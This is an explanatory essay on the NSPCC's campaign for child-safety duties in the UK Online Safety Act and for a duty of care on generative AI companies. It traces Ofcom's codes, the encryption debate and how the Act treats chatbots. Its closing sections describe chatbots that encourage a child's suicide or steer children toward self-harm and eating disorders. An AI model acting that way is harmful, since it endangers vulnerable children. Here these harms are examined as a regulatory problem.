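# The NSPCC's campaign for safety-by-design duties in the UK Online Safety Act and their extension to AI

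## The proposal for a regulator and a duty of care, 2018 to early 2021

The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC) is a British child protection charity that runs the Childline counselling service. In 2018 it began a campaign, Wild West Web, for a law that would make social networks answer to a regulator for the safety of the children who use them. Parliament passed such a law, the Online Safety Act, in 2023, and the NSPCC says its campaign helped bring this about. The charity has since asked for similar duties on companies that make generative AI.

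The campaign is based on two ideas. A duty of care is a legal duty to identify reasonably foreseeable harm to users and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Safety by design means reducing risk before harm occurs through the way a company builds and sets up its product, rather than only removing content afterwards.

### From voluntary codes to a campaign

In 2008 the clinical psychologist Tanya Byron reviewed children's online safety for the prime minister, Gordon Brown. She made 38 recommendations, including a voluntary code of practice for websites. Pooja Kumari, a policy officer at the NSPCC, counted 13 codes introduced over the next ten years and thought none had made a meaningful difference to children. The charity complained that the codes had few precise rules, little monitoring and no penalty for companies that ignored them.

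Byron, by then an NSPCC trustee, wrote the charity's follow-up in 2018. "It is much too late for a voluntary code for social networks," she told The Independent. It is unclear how many of her review's recommendations had been fully implemented. The NSPCC's *10 years since the Byron Review* (2018) gives 13, while the figures in the BBC's *NSPCC calls for immediate action on children's online safety* (11 ignored, seven partly implemented, four out of date) imply 16. Ministers were preparing another voluntary code, this time for social media, and The Knowledge Exchange's *Ten years on from Byron* (2018) noted that it would contain no measures against grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them.

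In a timeline attached to the NSPCC's *82% rise in online grooming crimes against children* (2023), the charity dates its first call for statutory regulation to April 2017 and its call for a duty of care to December 2017. A similar timeline on the news site OnTheWight credits it as the first to ask for such a duty. In 2019, though, the charity described its December 2017 submission more modestly, as a proposal that platforms should have to act in children's best interests. The detailed proposal for a duty of care came from William Perrin and Lorna Woods, who began publishing it in February 2018.

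The Wild West Web campaign started with a petition in April 2018, and the government promised new laws on internet harms the following month. The NSPCC's *We're making the internet safer* mentions 46,000 supporters alongside a government commitment in June 2018, but Rochdale Online's *Nine in 10 children back new laws to force tech firms to...* gives that as the petition's size a year later, when campaigners delivered it to Downing Street. The petition was only a few weeks old when the government made its promise, so it can hardly have decided the matter, and the charity's earlier lobbying may have counted for more.

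Kumari presented the campaign that September in *It's time to end the Wild West of the Web* (2018), on the blog Parenting for a Digital Future. She made four demands, none of which used the phrase "duty of care": minimum safeguarding standards with dedicated child accounts, annual transparency reports, penalties, and active steps by companies to find illegal behaviour.

### The evidence

The charity took its main statistic from police records, which it obtained through freedom of information requests. In 2017/18, police across the UK recorded over 3,500 offences of sexual communication with a child, which an adult commits by sending a child a sexual message. Of the offences in England and Wales for which police recorded the platform, 70% took place on Facebook, Snapchat or Instagram.

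That percentage covers only part of the offences. In an early version of the data, published in the East Anglian Daily Times' *3,000 grooming crimes on 80 platforms*, the method was known for 2,097 of 3,171 offences in England and Wales, about two thirds. The offence came into force in April 2017, so there was no earlier year for comparison. Police records also exclude unreported offences. The 70% does not show that the three networks were riskier per user than their smaller rivals. The charity conceded in 2020 that the share was "partly a function of scale", but said the largest companies also had the most money to spend on the problem. The figures do show that adults were committing this crime on mainstream services that children could join.

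Surveys of children showed some of what the police could not detect. In the charity's research, 15% of those aged 11 to 18 had received a request for sexual images or messages, and 7% of those aged 11 to 16 said they had shared a naked or semi-naked picture of themselves.

Nine in ten UK parents backed regulation that would make technology companies legally responsible for protecting children, and six in ten adults doubted that social networks protected children from grooming, according to an NSPCC survey reported in Rochdale Online's *88% of adults in the North West back social network regulation* (2019). Two months later, a second NSPCC survey found that three quarters of British adults favoured criminal sanctions for companies and their directors, as reported in the same outlet's *Over 70% of adults in the North West want social networks to...* (2019). Both surveys came from the campaigner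 and asked about an aim that few people oppose. They are good evidence that a minister could legislate without angering voters, but they don't show which legal design would work or what people would give up for it.

### The plan of February 2019

The NSPCC published its plan, *Taming the Wild West Web*, in February 2019, shortly before the government was due to set out its own. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills helped the NSPCC draft it. The central idea came from Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and Perrin, a former senior civil servant who had played a leading part in creating the communications regulator Ofcom.

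Perrin and Woods (2018), in *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*, compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, which are places that companies own and the public uses. The owner of such a place must take reasonable measures to protect the people in it from harm. Perrin and Woods modelled their proposal on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to keep the workplace safe but largely lets them choose how. Offices have changed greatly since 1974, and the duty still applies to them. Perrin and Woods expected a duty of care to last as well online, where any detailed rulebook would soon be out of date. The duty requires sufficient care, so a company can meet it even if some harm still occurs.

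In the charity's version, a platform would breach the duty if it could not show that it had rigorous processes for finding and addressing foreseeable risks, or if its design had directly caused material harm to children. Read literally, the second ground would apply even to a careful company. By September 2020 the charity had narrowed it to systemic failures that the company could reasonably have addressed.

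Day-to-day regulation would follow a cycle that also came from Perrin and Woods. The regulator would first identify the harms that matter, which had to include grooming and the production and distribution of child abuse images. Each platform's level of harm would then be measured to give a baseline, and the company would carry out a programme to reduce it. The regulator would measure again and, if the programme was inadequate, could order more safety measures or impose sanctions. In *Internet Harm Reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) likened this to how governments reduce pollution.

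Companies held most of the data needed for measurement, so the charity wanted the regulator to work on a precautionary principle. If a platform could reasonably be thought to harm children, the regulator could act without waiting for conclusive proof. The 2019 wording required evidence that a service was "definitively not harmful", which is a nearly impossible standard. The 2020 wording instead required "reasonable indicative evidence of harm" before the regulator could act. The charity also argued that companies would have a reason to release their data if doing so could clear their products and reduce the regulatory burden.

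#### Safety by design, with livestreaming as the example

The proposal included minimum safeguarding standards under the general duty, possibly as an enforceable code. Children's accounts would have the highest privacy settings from the start. Companies would write their rules in language a child could follow, handle complaints from children separately and quickly, and actively look for grooming.

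Suppose a 12-year-old girl starts livestreaming from her bedroom. On a service that relies on removing harmful content, a stranger can find the stream and ask her to undress. A moderator may later delete the recording, but the abuse has already happened and copies may exist. Under the NSPCC's plan, the company would have assessed the risk to children before launching livestreaming in the UK and shared the assessment with the regulator. The girl's account would have location turned off and contact details hidden, and only contacts she had approved could watch her stream, so the stranger would not see it. If an approved contact tried to abuse her, live moderation and software that detects nudity would provide a second barrier, and a moderator trained in child protection would handle her complaint.

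The main weakness of these defaults is that they don't protect a child whom the company takes for an adult. A persuasive groomer can also talk a child into approving him. To address the first problem, the charity suggested that companies use what they already know about their users, or treat everyone as under 18 until shown otherwise. In 2020 it supported age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age, but opposed hard age verification for social networks as intrusive and unfair to children. It also suggested further options for livestreaming, such as a waiting period before new users could broadcast and alerts for unusual spikes in children's views of a stream.

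Artificial intelligence appears in the plan only as a safety tool. Software would flag accounts for human review based on their pattern of contacts. For example, it could flag an adult who sends many requests to children, has many refused, and has no family or local connection to explain them. Start-ups would get help obtaining ready-made AI tools for the same job.

#### Which services, and what penalties

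A service would fall under the regulator if it met four tests:

- it was a commercial provider;
- it offered online services to UK users through a website, app or similar means;
- its users created the majority of its content;
- it provided social networking, messaging or comments, and encouraged users to interact.

Coverage would not depend on how a company described itself. Snapchat, which called itself a camera company, would be covered, as would the game-streaming site Twitch. Exemptions would apply to blogs, news sites with incidental comment sections, closed workplace networks and services that could show they kept children out. The tests focus on the danger of one user harming another through a service that lets them meet.

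The duty of care would apply to small services as well as large ones. Perrin and Woods initially proposed to cover only services with around a million users or more, but dropped the threshold in January 2019 after hearing that terrible harm to children could occur on small networks. The NSPCC feared that offenders would move to whichever sites the law left out. Instead of exempting small services, it proposed a grace period for new ones, which would notify the regulator after three months and then have roughly nine to twelve more months to comply.

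The charity wanted fines for the worst breaches to be on the scale of those in European data protection law, up to €20 million or 4% of annual global turnover, whichever was higher. Each platform would name a director personally responsible for the duty. A court could disqualify that director from running companies, and the director might also face prosecution. The company itself could also be criminally liable for a gross breach. The charity cited Germany as evidence that penalties work, because YouTube, Google and Twitter had dealt with over 90% of illegal hate speech there within the legal time limit. It gave Facebook's lower figure, 76%, in a footnote. The German law punishes slow removal, so these results are weak evidence for a law about design.

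### Vagueness and lawful speech

Critics worried that nobody could tell in advance what such a broad duty required, and that companies facing large fines would suppress legal speech to protect themselves.

Smith (2018), in *Take care with that social media duty of care*, questioned whether a platform's responsibilities should resemble those of a landowner or an employer. The comparison is weakest where words cause the harm. A broken stair hurts anyone who falls on it, and nobody loses anything when the owner mends it, but a post about self-harm may endanger one reader and comfort another, and its writer has a right to speak.

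Woods and Perrin answered the charge of vagueness by pointing to Ofcom, which had protected television and radio audiences from "offensive and harmful material" since 2003 and had managed to work out what harm meant. The precedent is limited, because broadcasters choose their programmes, whereas social networks carry what millions of strangers write. In *How to win the Wild West Web* (2020), the NSPCC defended a broad duty, arguing that a company with a fixed list of rules would tick the boxes and stop thinking, while one with a general duty would have to examine its own risks. The regulator would supply examples to guide firms. That is a fair reply, but it moves the hard definitions from Parliament to the regulator, and nobody could judge them until the regulator had written them.

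The NSPCC addressed concerns about free speech that Damian Tambini had raised in a 2019 response to the government's plans. In the charity's summary, drastic sanctions might entrench the largest companies and deter others from offering social media, with a chilling effect on expression. Tambini wanted the duty of care to be enforced more strongly against illegal content than against legal content that may cause harm. The NSPCC replied that a sensible regulator would use its powers proportionately, and that weaker enforcement for legal content would give companies a reason to neglect posts that encourage children to hurt themselves. It also argued that free expression is not absolute, because states have a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect children from physical and mental harm.

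The charity's best reply was that the duty should cover how platforms recommend and amplify harmful material to children, not the removal of particular legal posts. This answers much of the objection, since a writer's right to publish something does not include a right to have an algorithm recommend it to a 13-year-old. But the charity made an exception for pictures taken before or after abuse, which offenders collect as a series. It wanted these taken down even though they may be lawful individually. The exception is narrow and easy to defend, but it shows that a duty about systems can still lead to decisions about content.

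Monitoring was also a difficulty. The charity said that no law stopped platforms from searching for groomers. This was true of voluntary searches, but Woods and Perrin pointed out that European law barred governments from requiring general monitoring, to protect speech and privacy. The charity's first answer was to rely on patterns of contact, which software can analyse without reading messages. By 2020 it also wanted platforms to scan private messages for abuse images, which led to a long dispute over encryption.

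### Six tests and a scorecard

The government quickly adopted the outline of the idea. Its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 proposed an independent regulator and a legal duty of care, and in February 2020 it named Ofcom as the likely regulator, as the charity had suggested. No bill had followed by September 2020, when the charity, worried that ministers were wavering, set six tests for the legislation. Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly had died by suicide after seeing self-harm posts on social media, supported the tests in the NSPCC's *Our six tests for government to create laws to protect children online*.

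The government published its final proposals that December. In *Delivering a Duty of Care*, published in March 2021, the charity marked them against 27 indicators.

| Test | The charity's verdict, March 2021 |
|---|---|
| A broad duty of care based on principles | Broadly satisfied, with some points left to Ofcom |
| Action on online child sexual abuse | Partly met; nothing adequate on risks that cross platforms, or on legal material that helps abusers |
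| Action on legal but harmful content | Concerns; much left to Ofcom, and many commercial pornography sites outside the plans |
| Transparency and investigation powers | Partly met; two of five indicators unmet, both on companies' duties to disclose |
| Criminal and financial sanctions | Two of four indicators unmet |
| A funded advocate for children | Two of three indicators unmet |

The government had met nine indicators or come close enough to satisfy the charity. Another nine were largely or wholly unmet, and the rest were partly met or still undecided. The charity had both chosen the indicators and judged whether they were met, and it gave a duty to assess risks to particular groups of users the same weight as the duty of care itself. Several indicators concerned how Ofcom would act under a law that did not yet exist. The score is best read as a measure of how far ministers still were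 from what the charity wanted.

Ministers had proposed fines of up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, which went further than the NSPCC had first asked. The charity now doubted that even these would deter companies with billions in the bank, and put more weight on making senior managers personally liable. The government had retreated on this point. Directors could face criminal sanctions only for failing to cooperate with Ofcom's investigations and requests for information, and not until at least two years after regulation began. A manager who approved an unsafe product but cooperated with Ofcom would not have faced these sanctions.

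## What the Act contained and what the NSPCC found missing, 2021 to 2025

The government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, two months after the NSPCC's scorecard. Two prime ministers left office before the Bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, according to the *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes*. Before it passed, ministers dropped its duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, which opponents had attacked as censorship, and kept the duties that protect children.

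### How the Act works

The Act's main duties apply to user-to-user services and search services. The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one on which people can encounter content that other users have created, uploaded or shared. Social networks, messaging apps and many online games fit this definition. A search service is, or includes, a search engine covering more than one website or database. Separate duties apply to sites that publish their own pornography. The government's 2020 plans had left out many of these sites, which annoyed the NSPCC.

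A company first carries out a risk assessment, rating its service as high, medium or low risk for each type of illegal harm. Under the illegal content duties, it must then take proportionate measures to keep users away from the worst illegal material, reduce the risk that offenders use the service for crimes such as grooming, and take illegal material down quickly.

The company must also work out whether children are likely to use the service. Ofcom lets it conclude that children cannot use the service only if it has highly effective age assurance. If children are likely to use it, the children's safety duties also apply. A user-to-user service must then prevent children of any age from encountering pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It must also protect the age groups at risk from other harmful material, such as bullying and violent content.

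Ofcom's codes of practice list measures companies can take to meet these duties. A company may choose different measures if it keeps a record of how they meet the duties. The maximum fines stayed as ministers had proposed, with the 10% calculated on a company's worldwide revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

The opening section of the *Online Safety Act 2023* states that its duties "seek to secure" that services are "safe by design", the phrase the charity had hoped for, and that children get a higher standard of protection than adults. This wording states a purpose but does not itself order a company to do anything. The Act does not define "safe by design", and Woods's *Safety by Design* interprets it using the older ideas of privacy by design and security by design.

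The official commentary on the *Online Safety Act 2023* calls its binding rules "duties of care", in the plural. The NSPCC had proposed a single duty that would require companies to deal with any reasonably foreseeable harm, whatever its cause. The Act instead requires them to deal with harms that Parliament listed or defined, on the kinds of service that Parliament described. A general duty could directly cover an app design that keeps children awake with endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. The Act's duties to children are about harmful content, so they apply to this design mainly when it leads children to such content. However, the narrower duties give companies a better idea of what the law requires, as critics of a broad duty had wanted.

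### What the charity gained in Parliament

The NSPCC had wanted a scheme for senior managers modelled on financial regulation. Managers with significant influence would have had to follow conduct rules, and Ofcom could have fined, censured or barred those who broke them. Prosecution would have been a last resort for repeated and systemic failures. The draft Bill kept to the narrower offences ministers had already proposed.

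In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs backed an amendment, which the NSPCC campaigned for, that would have made managers criminally liable for breaching the duties to children. Ministers avoided a likely defeat by promising a narrower offence. Ofcom must first find a breach and issue a confirmation decision, which can order the company to remedy the breach. A company that disobeys an order concerning child sexual abuse or certain children's safety duties commits a crime, and so does a senior manager who agreed to the failure or whose neglect caused it.

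The charity's influence is easier to trace here than on its other demands, though the rebels' votes forced the concession. The result still falls short of what the NSPCC asked for. Launching an unsafe product is not in itself an offence, and a manager risks prosecution only if Ofcom later orders a change and the company fails to make it. In 2024 the NSPCC complained that Ofcom's draft enforcement guidance did not explain how the regulator would use the power. The charity wanted companies to name a responsible manager whenever they received a decision ordering a change.

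The Act did not create the funded advocate for children that the NSPCC wanted. The charity had proposed a statutory body, paid for by a levy on the industry, like those that represent users of postal services and public transport. It argued that technology companies would otherwise outspend everyone else in debates before the regulator, and that nobody should assume charities could go on filling the gap. The argument has some force, although charities such as the NSPCC might have hoped to receive some of the money. The Act does allow recognised organisations to bring "supercomplaints" about systemic problems, an idea that the government had already proposed and the charity supported.

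The outcome on cross-platform risk is less clear. A groomer may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a chat app and finish on an encrypted messaging service, so that no single company sees the whole crime. The NSPCC wanted Ofcom to have a legal duty to address this, and wanted platforms to share intelligence about offenders. The Act has no express duty of that kind. During the Commons committee stage in 2022, however, ministers said that a service's risk assessment must consider users it directs to illegal content elsewhere, and that companies must collaborate reasonably. Those assurances addressed an argument the NSPCC had been making since at least 2021, but a minister's reading of a Bill is much weaker than a duty written into it. In 2024 the charity was still asking Ofcom to act on cross-platform risk.

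It did better on material that helps abusers but is not itself illegal. The Act requires services to reduce the risk that offenders will use them to "facilitate" serious crimes. The charity relied on this wording when it asked Ofcom to cover "tribute sites", where offenders set up profiles in the names of known abuse victims to guide one another to illegal images.

### The first codes

Ofcom opened its consultation on illegal harms less than two weeks after the Act passed, and another on children's safety in May 2024. The NSPCC supported most of the proposed measures, including software that compares uploads with known abuse images and default settings that make it harder for adult strangers to find and contact children. The default settings resembled part of the charity's 2019 plan.

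The NSPCC's main complaint was that the codes would change little at the companies that mattered most. In the police data it cited, Snapchat and Meta's apps accounted for 73% of grooming offences and 76% of child abuse image offences, yet those companies already did much of what the illegal harms code recommended. The charity blamed Ofcom's standard of evidence. If the regulator recommends only measures that the industry has already widely adopted, it can only bring lagging companies up to the existing norm.

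The charity criticised the illegal harms code for having no measure to detect new abuse images, as opposed to copies of known ones, and wanted a future code to tackle abuse on livestreams. It also objected to Ofcom's definition of a large service as one with over seven million monthly UK users, about a tenth of the population. A service used by a tenth of the UK's 14 million children could have as few as 1.4 million users. The charity gave the example of Kik, a messaging app that probably fell below the threshold but had featured in over 450 grooming cases in six years.

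The NSPCC's *Consultation response form* on the draft children's codes pointed out that they had no measure to deal with features that keep children online, such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scrolling, even though Ofcom's own register of risks identified these as harmful. The draft also had no specific measure to enforce minimum ages, though half of children aged 3 to 12 had used at least one social media app or site. Some of the 38 young people the charity consulted for the response said streaks and endless scrolling harmed them even when the content did not.

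### The safe harbour

These gaps mattered more because of what lawyers call a safe harbour in section 49 of the Act. If a company takes the relevant measures that a code recommends for a duty, Ofcom must treat it as complying with that duty.

Suppose a company that runs a chat app finds, in its risk assessment, that adults are using group invitations to reach children, but the codes recommend no measures for group invitations. If the company adopts every measure that does apply to it, Ofcom must treat it as having met its safety duties under section 49, even if it does nothing about the invitations. This protection does not cover the duty to carry out a risk assessment, so a company can still break the law by failing to look for the danger.

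The NSPCC thought this would also discourage innovation. A safety team that wanted money for a new tool would have to explain to its managers why the company should pay for something it did not need for compliance. The charity proposed that the codes set outcomes, such as fewer fake profiles, and let companies decide how to achieve them. Companies would have to devise and record their own measures for major harms that no listed measure covered. In 2021, when the government was still describing the codes as flexible guidance, the charity had warned that they might become "unhelpfully prescriptive".

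Some companies also disliked the arrangement. Airbnb argued that firms might follow a prescribed measure to secure the safe harbour even when a different one would work better, and Meta wanted more than one way to qualify for it.

Ofcom replied in December 2024, in *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, that it had no discretion over the safe harbour because Parliament had put it in the Act. The Act also requires measures to be clear, detailed and proportionate. Ofcom said it could not recommend that companies deal with all their remaining risks, because it could not assess the cost of unspecified steps and companies could not tell when they had complied. But it strengthened its governance measures so that companies would have to track the risks that remained after they had applied the codes and report on them internally. On safety by design, it pointed to the default settings for children,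 safety checks when companies test changes to their recommendation systems, and better controls for users. It said more measures would follow, and that waiting for a fuller set would have delayed the first protections.

The legal part of this answer is convincing, because an instruction to fix everything would bring back the general duty that Parliament had not enacted. But tracking a risk internally is no substitute for reducing it, and Ofcom had some room to do what the NSPCC wanted for particular risks, since it said that some of its measures already set an outcome or described an action only in general terms.

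In 2025, the NSPCC commissioned research from PA Consulting, which created fake profiles of a teenage girl on ten popular platforms. According to STV News' *Social media platforms 'failing to protect girls from harm at every stage'*, the research found that detailed profiles made it too easy for adult strangers to pick out girls and message them. The NSPCC used the findings to press Ofcom again to fill the gaps in its illegal harms codes.

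The codes on illegal content came into force on 17 March 2025 (HSF Kramer, *Key online safety measures and status*, 2025), and those on children's safety followed on 25 July (Mishcon de Reya, *Online safety*, 2025).

### Private messages and encryption

The NSPCC got private messaging into the Act. It had good reason to want this, since Office for National Statistics figures show that 74% of children contacted online by a stranger first heard from that person by private message. But the Act treats private messages differently from public posts. Ofcom's codes cannot recommend software that scans the content of private messages. To require a company to use such software, Ofcom must first get a report from an independent expert and then issue the company a separate notice, and the software must meet approved standards of accuracy.

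End-to-end encryption makes the problem harder because only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the company carrying it. The National Crime Agency warned that Meta's plans to encrypt Facebook Messenger and Instagram messages could cut the number of abuse alerts the agency received from Meta by 92%. The NSPCC's *Private messaging and the rollout of end-to-end encryption* urged companies to go ahead with encryption only if they could show that children's safety would not suffer, but the NSPCC did not ask for a ban.

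Encryption also protects people, including children, by keeping their messages from thieves, stalkers, abusive relatives and hostile governments. Technology companies argued, in The Independent's *Children will be ‘left exposed to sexual abuse online’*, that criminals and authoritarian regimes could exploit any backdoor built for the security services. One alternative is for software to scan a picture on the sender's phone before encryption. This leaves the encryption intact, but the software inspects the messages of every user of the app, nearly all of them innocent, and a government could later require it to look for other things. The president of the messaging app Signal said in 2023 that the company would not comply with such a requirement.

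Accuracy depends on what the software is used to detect. The charity cited an estimate that PhotoDNA, a tool for matching known abuse images, makes a false match less than once in a trillion. Classifying new pictures is harder. If people sent a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would flag 10,000 innocent pictures a day.

The NSPCC used polling to support its case. Its *Public backs action to prevent child abuse in private messaging* reported that 73% of 1,723 UK adults supported the Bill's power to require detection technology in encrypted apps where there was a significant risk to children. The poll shows that the aim was popular, but not that it could be achieved safely. The power stayed in the Act, but in September 2023 a minister had told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible, so both sides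 could claim some success.

Ofcom's final illegal harms codes, published in December 2024, caused another argument over similar wording. They required user-to-user services to remove illegal content only where this was "technically feasible". In February 2025 the NSPCC, Barnardo's and other charities wrote to two cabinet ministers, calling this an unacceptable loophole (NSPCC, *More than 100 child sexual abuse image crimes being recorded by police*, 2025). They were worried about existing services and also about incentives, because a company that designs a product so that it cannot remove abuse images has less to do under the code than one that can. But a company could not comply with a rule to delete messages it has no means of finding.

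The police figures published with the letter are weaker evidence about encryption than about messaging. Police had recorded which platform was used in 7,338 abuse image offences. Half of these were on Snapchat and 6% were on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages end to end. Encryption may hide offences from the count, so the low WhatsApp figure does not show that the app is safe.

In November 2025 the NSPCC published *Tools to combat online harms*, a report on what companies could do without reading everyone's messages. The consultancy PUBLIC reviewed the literature and consulted 25 experts for it. The report divided grooming into four stages: approaching a child, gaining trust, deepening that trust while isolating the child, and keeping control. It recommended combining tools to cover every stage. For example, platforms could share warnings about suspicious users, and a child's phone could blur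 nude images.

The charity also returned to its 2019 idea of spotting groomers by their patterns of contact. Such metadata can reveal a good deal about a person's life, but analysing it does not require breaking encryption. Blurring an image on a child's own phone is even less intrusive if the phone reports nothing to anyone, but if it sends a report to a company or the police, most of the objections to scanning apply. PUBLIC's method could identify promising tools but could not measure how much grooming they would prevent.

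New police figures accompanied the research. The NSPCC's *Data shows how criminals are using private messaging platforms* reported that forces had recorded 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in a year. Among forces with comparable data, the number had almost doubled since 2017/18, though part of the rise may reflect better reporting. Police could identify the platform in only 2,111 cases (29%), and Snapchat accounted for 40% of those. The ranking of apps is uncertain because the platform is unknown in most cases.

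The government was then asked in Parliament to assess the research. In his reply of 28 November, *Internet*, Narayan (2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the research but said its data predated the Act's child safety duties, which he expected to do much to reduce the harms. He was right that the figures could not show whether the new regime was working. But grooming is a crime, so the illegal content duties address it most directly, and the NSPCC objected to what the codes under those duties left out. Newer crime figures would not answer that objection. In June 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, was still asking for safeguards in encrypted messaging, the first of the key recommendations in IWF (2026).

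## The case for covering generative AI, 2023 to 2025

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. Children contacted Childline about AI as early as 2019, and the NSPCC was raising the subject publicly by the time the Online Safety Act passed. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI must be a force for good and not a threat* (2023) describes an event about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse that the foundation and the Home Office held on 30 October 2023. This was four days after the Act became law and just before the government's AI Safety Summit. Sir Peter Wanless, then the NSPCC's chief executive, wanted developers to consider children's safety explicitly from the start, and named safety by design as the goal.

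Ministers thought the new law already dealt with much of this. In a written answer that month, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the government said the law would regulate AI-generated content that users shared on social media.

That answer suited the problems children were then reporting. According to the NSPCC's *New partnership as young people contact Childline about AI related sexual abuse* (2024), most contacts that mentioned AI were about fake sexual images, or threats to make them for blackmail. A few young people had made such images themselves. ChatGPT came up only occasionally, usually when a child wanted information or reassurance. Abusers used AI tools to make the pictures but reached children through ordinary social and messaging apps. The apps children named included Instagram, WhatsApp, Wizz and Snapchat, and the charity specified that it did not mean Snapchat's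 chatbot.

The charity took a similar view in its 2024 response to Ofcom's draft children's codes. In answer to Question 9, about risks from generative AI on user-to-user and search services, the NSPCC named abuse images, grooming, bullying and misinformation, and said it thought AI was mostly making known dangers worse. For example, realistic fakes could slow police efforts to identify real victims, and offenders might automate their conversations to groom many children at once. The charity treated these harms as covered by the Act and asked Ofcom to make services assess them, accept reports about AI content and track how much of it they carried. It also asked Ofcom to publish a report on any gaps in Ofcom's powers, which suggests the charity suspected there were some.

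### The January 2025 study

The NSPCC asked for a new law seven months after polling the public on generative AI. Its *Viewing Generative AI and children's safety in the round* (2025) combined three kinds of evidence. AWO, a legal and technology consultancy, carried out two phases of interviews and a workshop with people who worked in child safety, AI development and policy. A panel of 11 young people aged 13 to 16 gave their views on the risks and on who should deal with them. The charity also drew on what it had learned from Childline.

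*Generative AI and Child Safety* (Botton, Harrington and colleagues), AWO's own report on the research, distinguished four ways in which children come to harm. A child may see AI-generated material, make it, appear in it, or be the target of someone who uses it. These can overlap. A 14-year-old boy told Childline that he had been talking to a girl who wanted pictures of him. To hide his identity, he sent her a friend's face on an AI-generated body. She put the friend's face on a naked body and demanded £50 not to post it.

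The study's seven risks appear in the NSPCC's *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* (2025):

- sexual grooming;
- sexual harassment;
- bullying;
- extortion for money;
- child sexual abuse and exploitation material;
- harmful content;
- harmful advertisements and recommendations.

Most of these problems existed before generative AI gave offenders a new tool. Quinn's *NSPCC Warns of GenAI's Growing Risk to UK Children* describes how offenders used AI to look younger or change their apparent gender in photographs, then approached children through fake profiles. Some harms involved no offender, as when chatbots gave false medical advice or steered children towards eating disorders and self-harm.

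The study set out 27 solutions, including technical, educational, legislative and policy changes, and the charity called them a baseline. One was to remove child abuse images from training data. This is worth doing, although a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may still be able to combine the two. Another was to assess a model's risks before release, much as the charity had wanted social networks to do before they launched livestreaming. The charity also wanted developers to be open about how people use their systems and to allow audits involving child safety experts.

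The NSPCC wanted companies to put children's safety and rights first when designing their products, and the government to make that responsibility a statutory duty of care on generative AI companies. It called for children's needs and experiences to be central to decisions about the technology, and for government, universities and regulators to fund better research. It also wanted ministers to slow down their plans for AI until the duty was law.

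### How far the evidence goes

The study is good evidence of how harm can happen. Specialists see methods that police statistics don't record, and Childline hears from children who may have told nobody else. But the study can't show how common these harms are. AWO asked its experts about hypothetical risks as well as evidenced ones, and people who work on child abuse see the worst cases. The young people were 11 members of the NSPCC's own advisory group, too few to represent the country's teenagers.

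Childline's figures aren't a reliable measure of harm from AI either. In January 2024 the charity said that contacts about AI were still relatively low, but withheld the number to protect confidentiality. By the following spring, it had reported 178 counselling sessions in one year in which AI-related phrases were mentioned, according to Magzter's *AI abuse 'a bigger danger to children than social media'*, which reproduced an interview with the charity's new chief executive, Chris Sherwood. As a measure of harm, 178 could be somewhat too high, because children who mentioned AI were not necessarily reporting harm from it. The main concerns in those sessions included mental health, school problems, bullying and sexual abuse. The number could also be far too low, because many children who are harmed never contact a helpline.

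Other organisations had evidence of scale, though on narrower questions. The Independent reported that the Internet Watch Foundation had found 3,152 AI abuse images on one dark web forum in a month. That shows offenders were producing such images in quantity, but not how many children they depicted. *Me, myself & AI* (2025), a study by another children's charity, Internet Matters, found that children used chatbots for friendship as well as for help with learning. A survey can estimate how many children do this, but finding out whether they are worse off as a result takes a different kind of research.

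The research company Savanta polled 3,356 UK adults online for the NSPCC in June 2024 and weighted the results by region and gender. In the poll, 78% preferred safety checks on new generative AI products, even if these caused delays, to a quick launch without them. 89% had at least some concern that the technology might be unsafe for children.

This was a fairer question than those in the charity's earlier polls, because the safer option involved a delay. Still, the question did not say how long the delay would be, and the only alternative was to have no checks at all. Random error in a sample of this size is only a point or two, so the wording matters much more. The poll is evidence of support for testing products before release. It is weaker evidence of support for a statutory duty of care, which a government could reject while still requiring tests, and respondents were not asked whether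 ministers should slow down their AI plans.

### Three chatbots under the Act

The Act applies to a chatbot only if the service fits one of the Act's categories, so two chatbots built on the same model can have different legal duties. Ofcom, the regulator, explained its interpretation in *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) and *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025).

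Suppose a user creates a chatbot that imitates a dead teenager and publishes it on a site where others can talk to it. A 14-year-old finds it, and it encourages him to kill himself. Ofcom treats the site as a user-to-user service because one user made the chatbot and another can encounter it. The chatbot's words count as user-generated content. The company running the site must assess the risk of such conversations, give the boy an easy way to report the chatbot, and protect children from material encouraging suicide.

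Ofcom wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and after users of a chatbot platform had made chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager.

Suppose a 13-year-old asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly, and it builds its answer from live results on health websites and patient forums. Because the chatbot searches more than one website, Ofcom treats it as a search service. The company must assess the risk that children will encounter harmful material through it and take proportionate measures to reduce that risk. It is less clear what happens when the chatbot answers the child's next question without searching. In its letter, Ofcom classified services by what they enable people to do and did not discuss how the duties apply from one answer to the next.

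**A stand-alone chatbot.** The girl might instead ask the same question of a chatbot that answers only from its own model, without searching the web, in a conversation nobody else can see or join. Under Ofcom's 2025 guidance, this chatbot is outside the Act if it also cannot generate pornographic content. It might give the same dangerous answer as the searching chatbot, but the company has no duty under the Act to assess or reduce the risk.

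Ofcom counts a chatbot service as user-to-user if users can share the chatbot's answers with one another on the service or talk to it together in a group. But this does not obviously protect a child who uses the chatbot alone. Mark Bunting, an Ofcom director, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the Act would capture a model's output "where it is shared".

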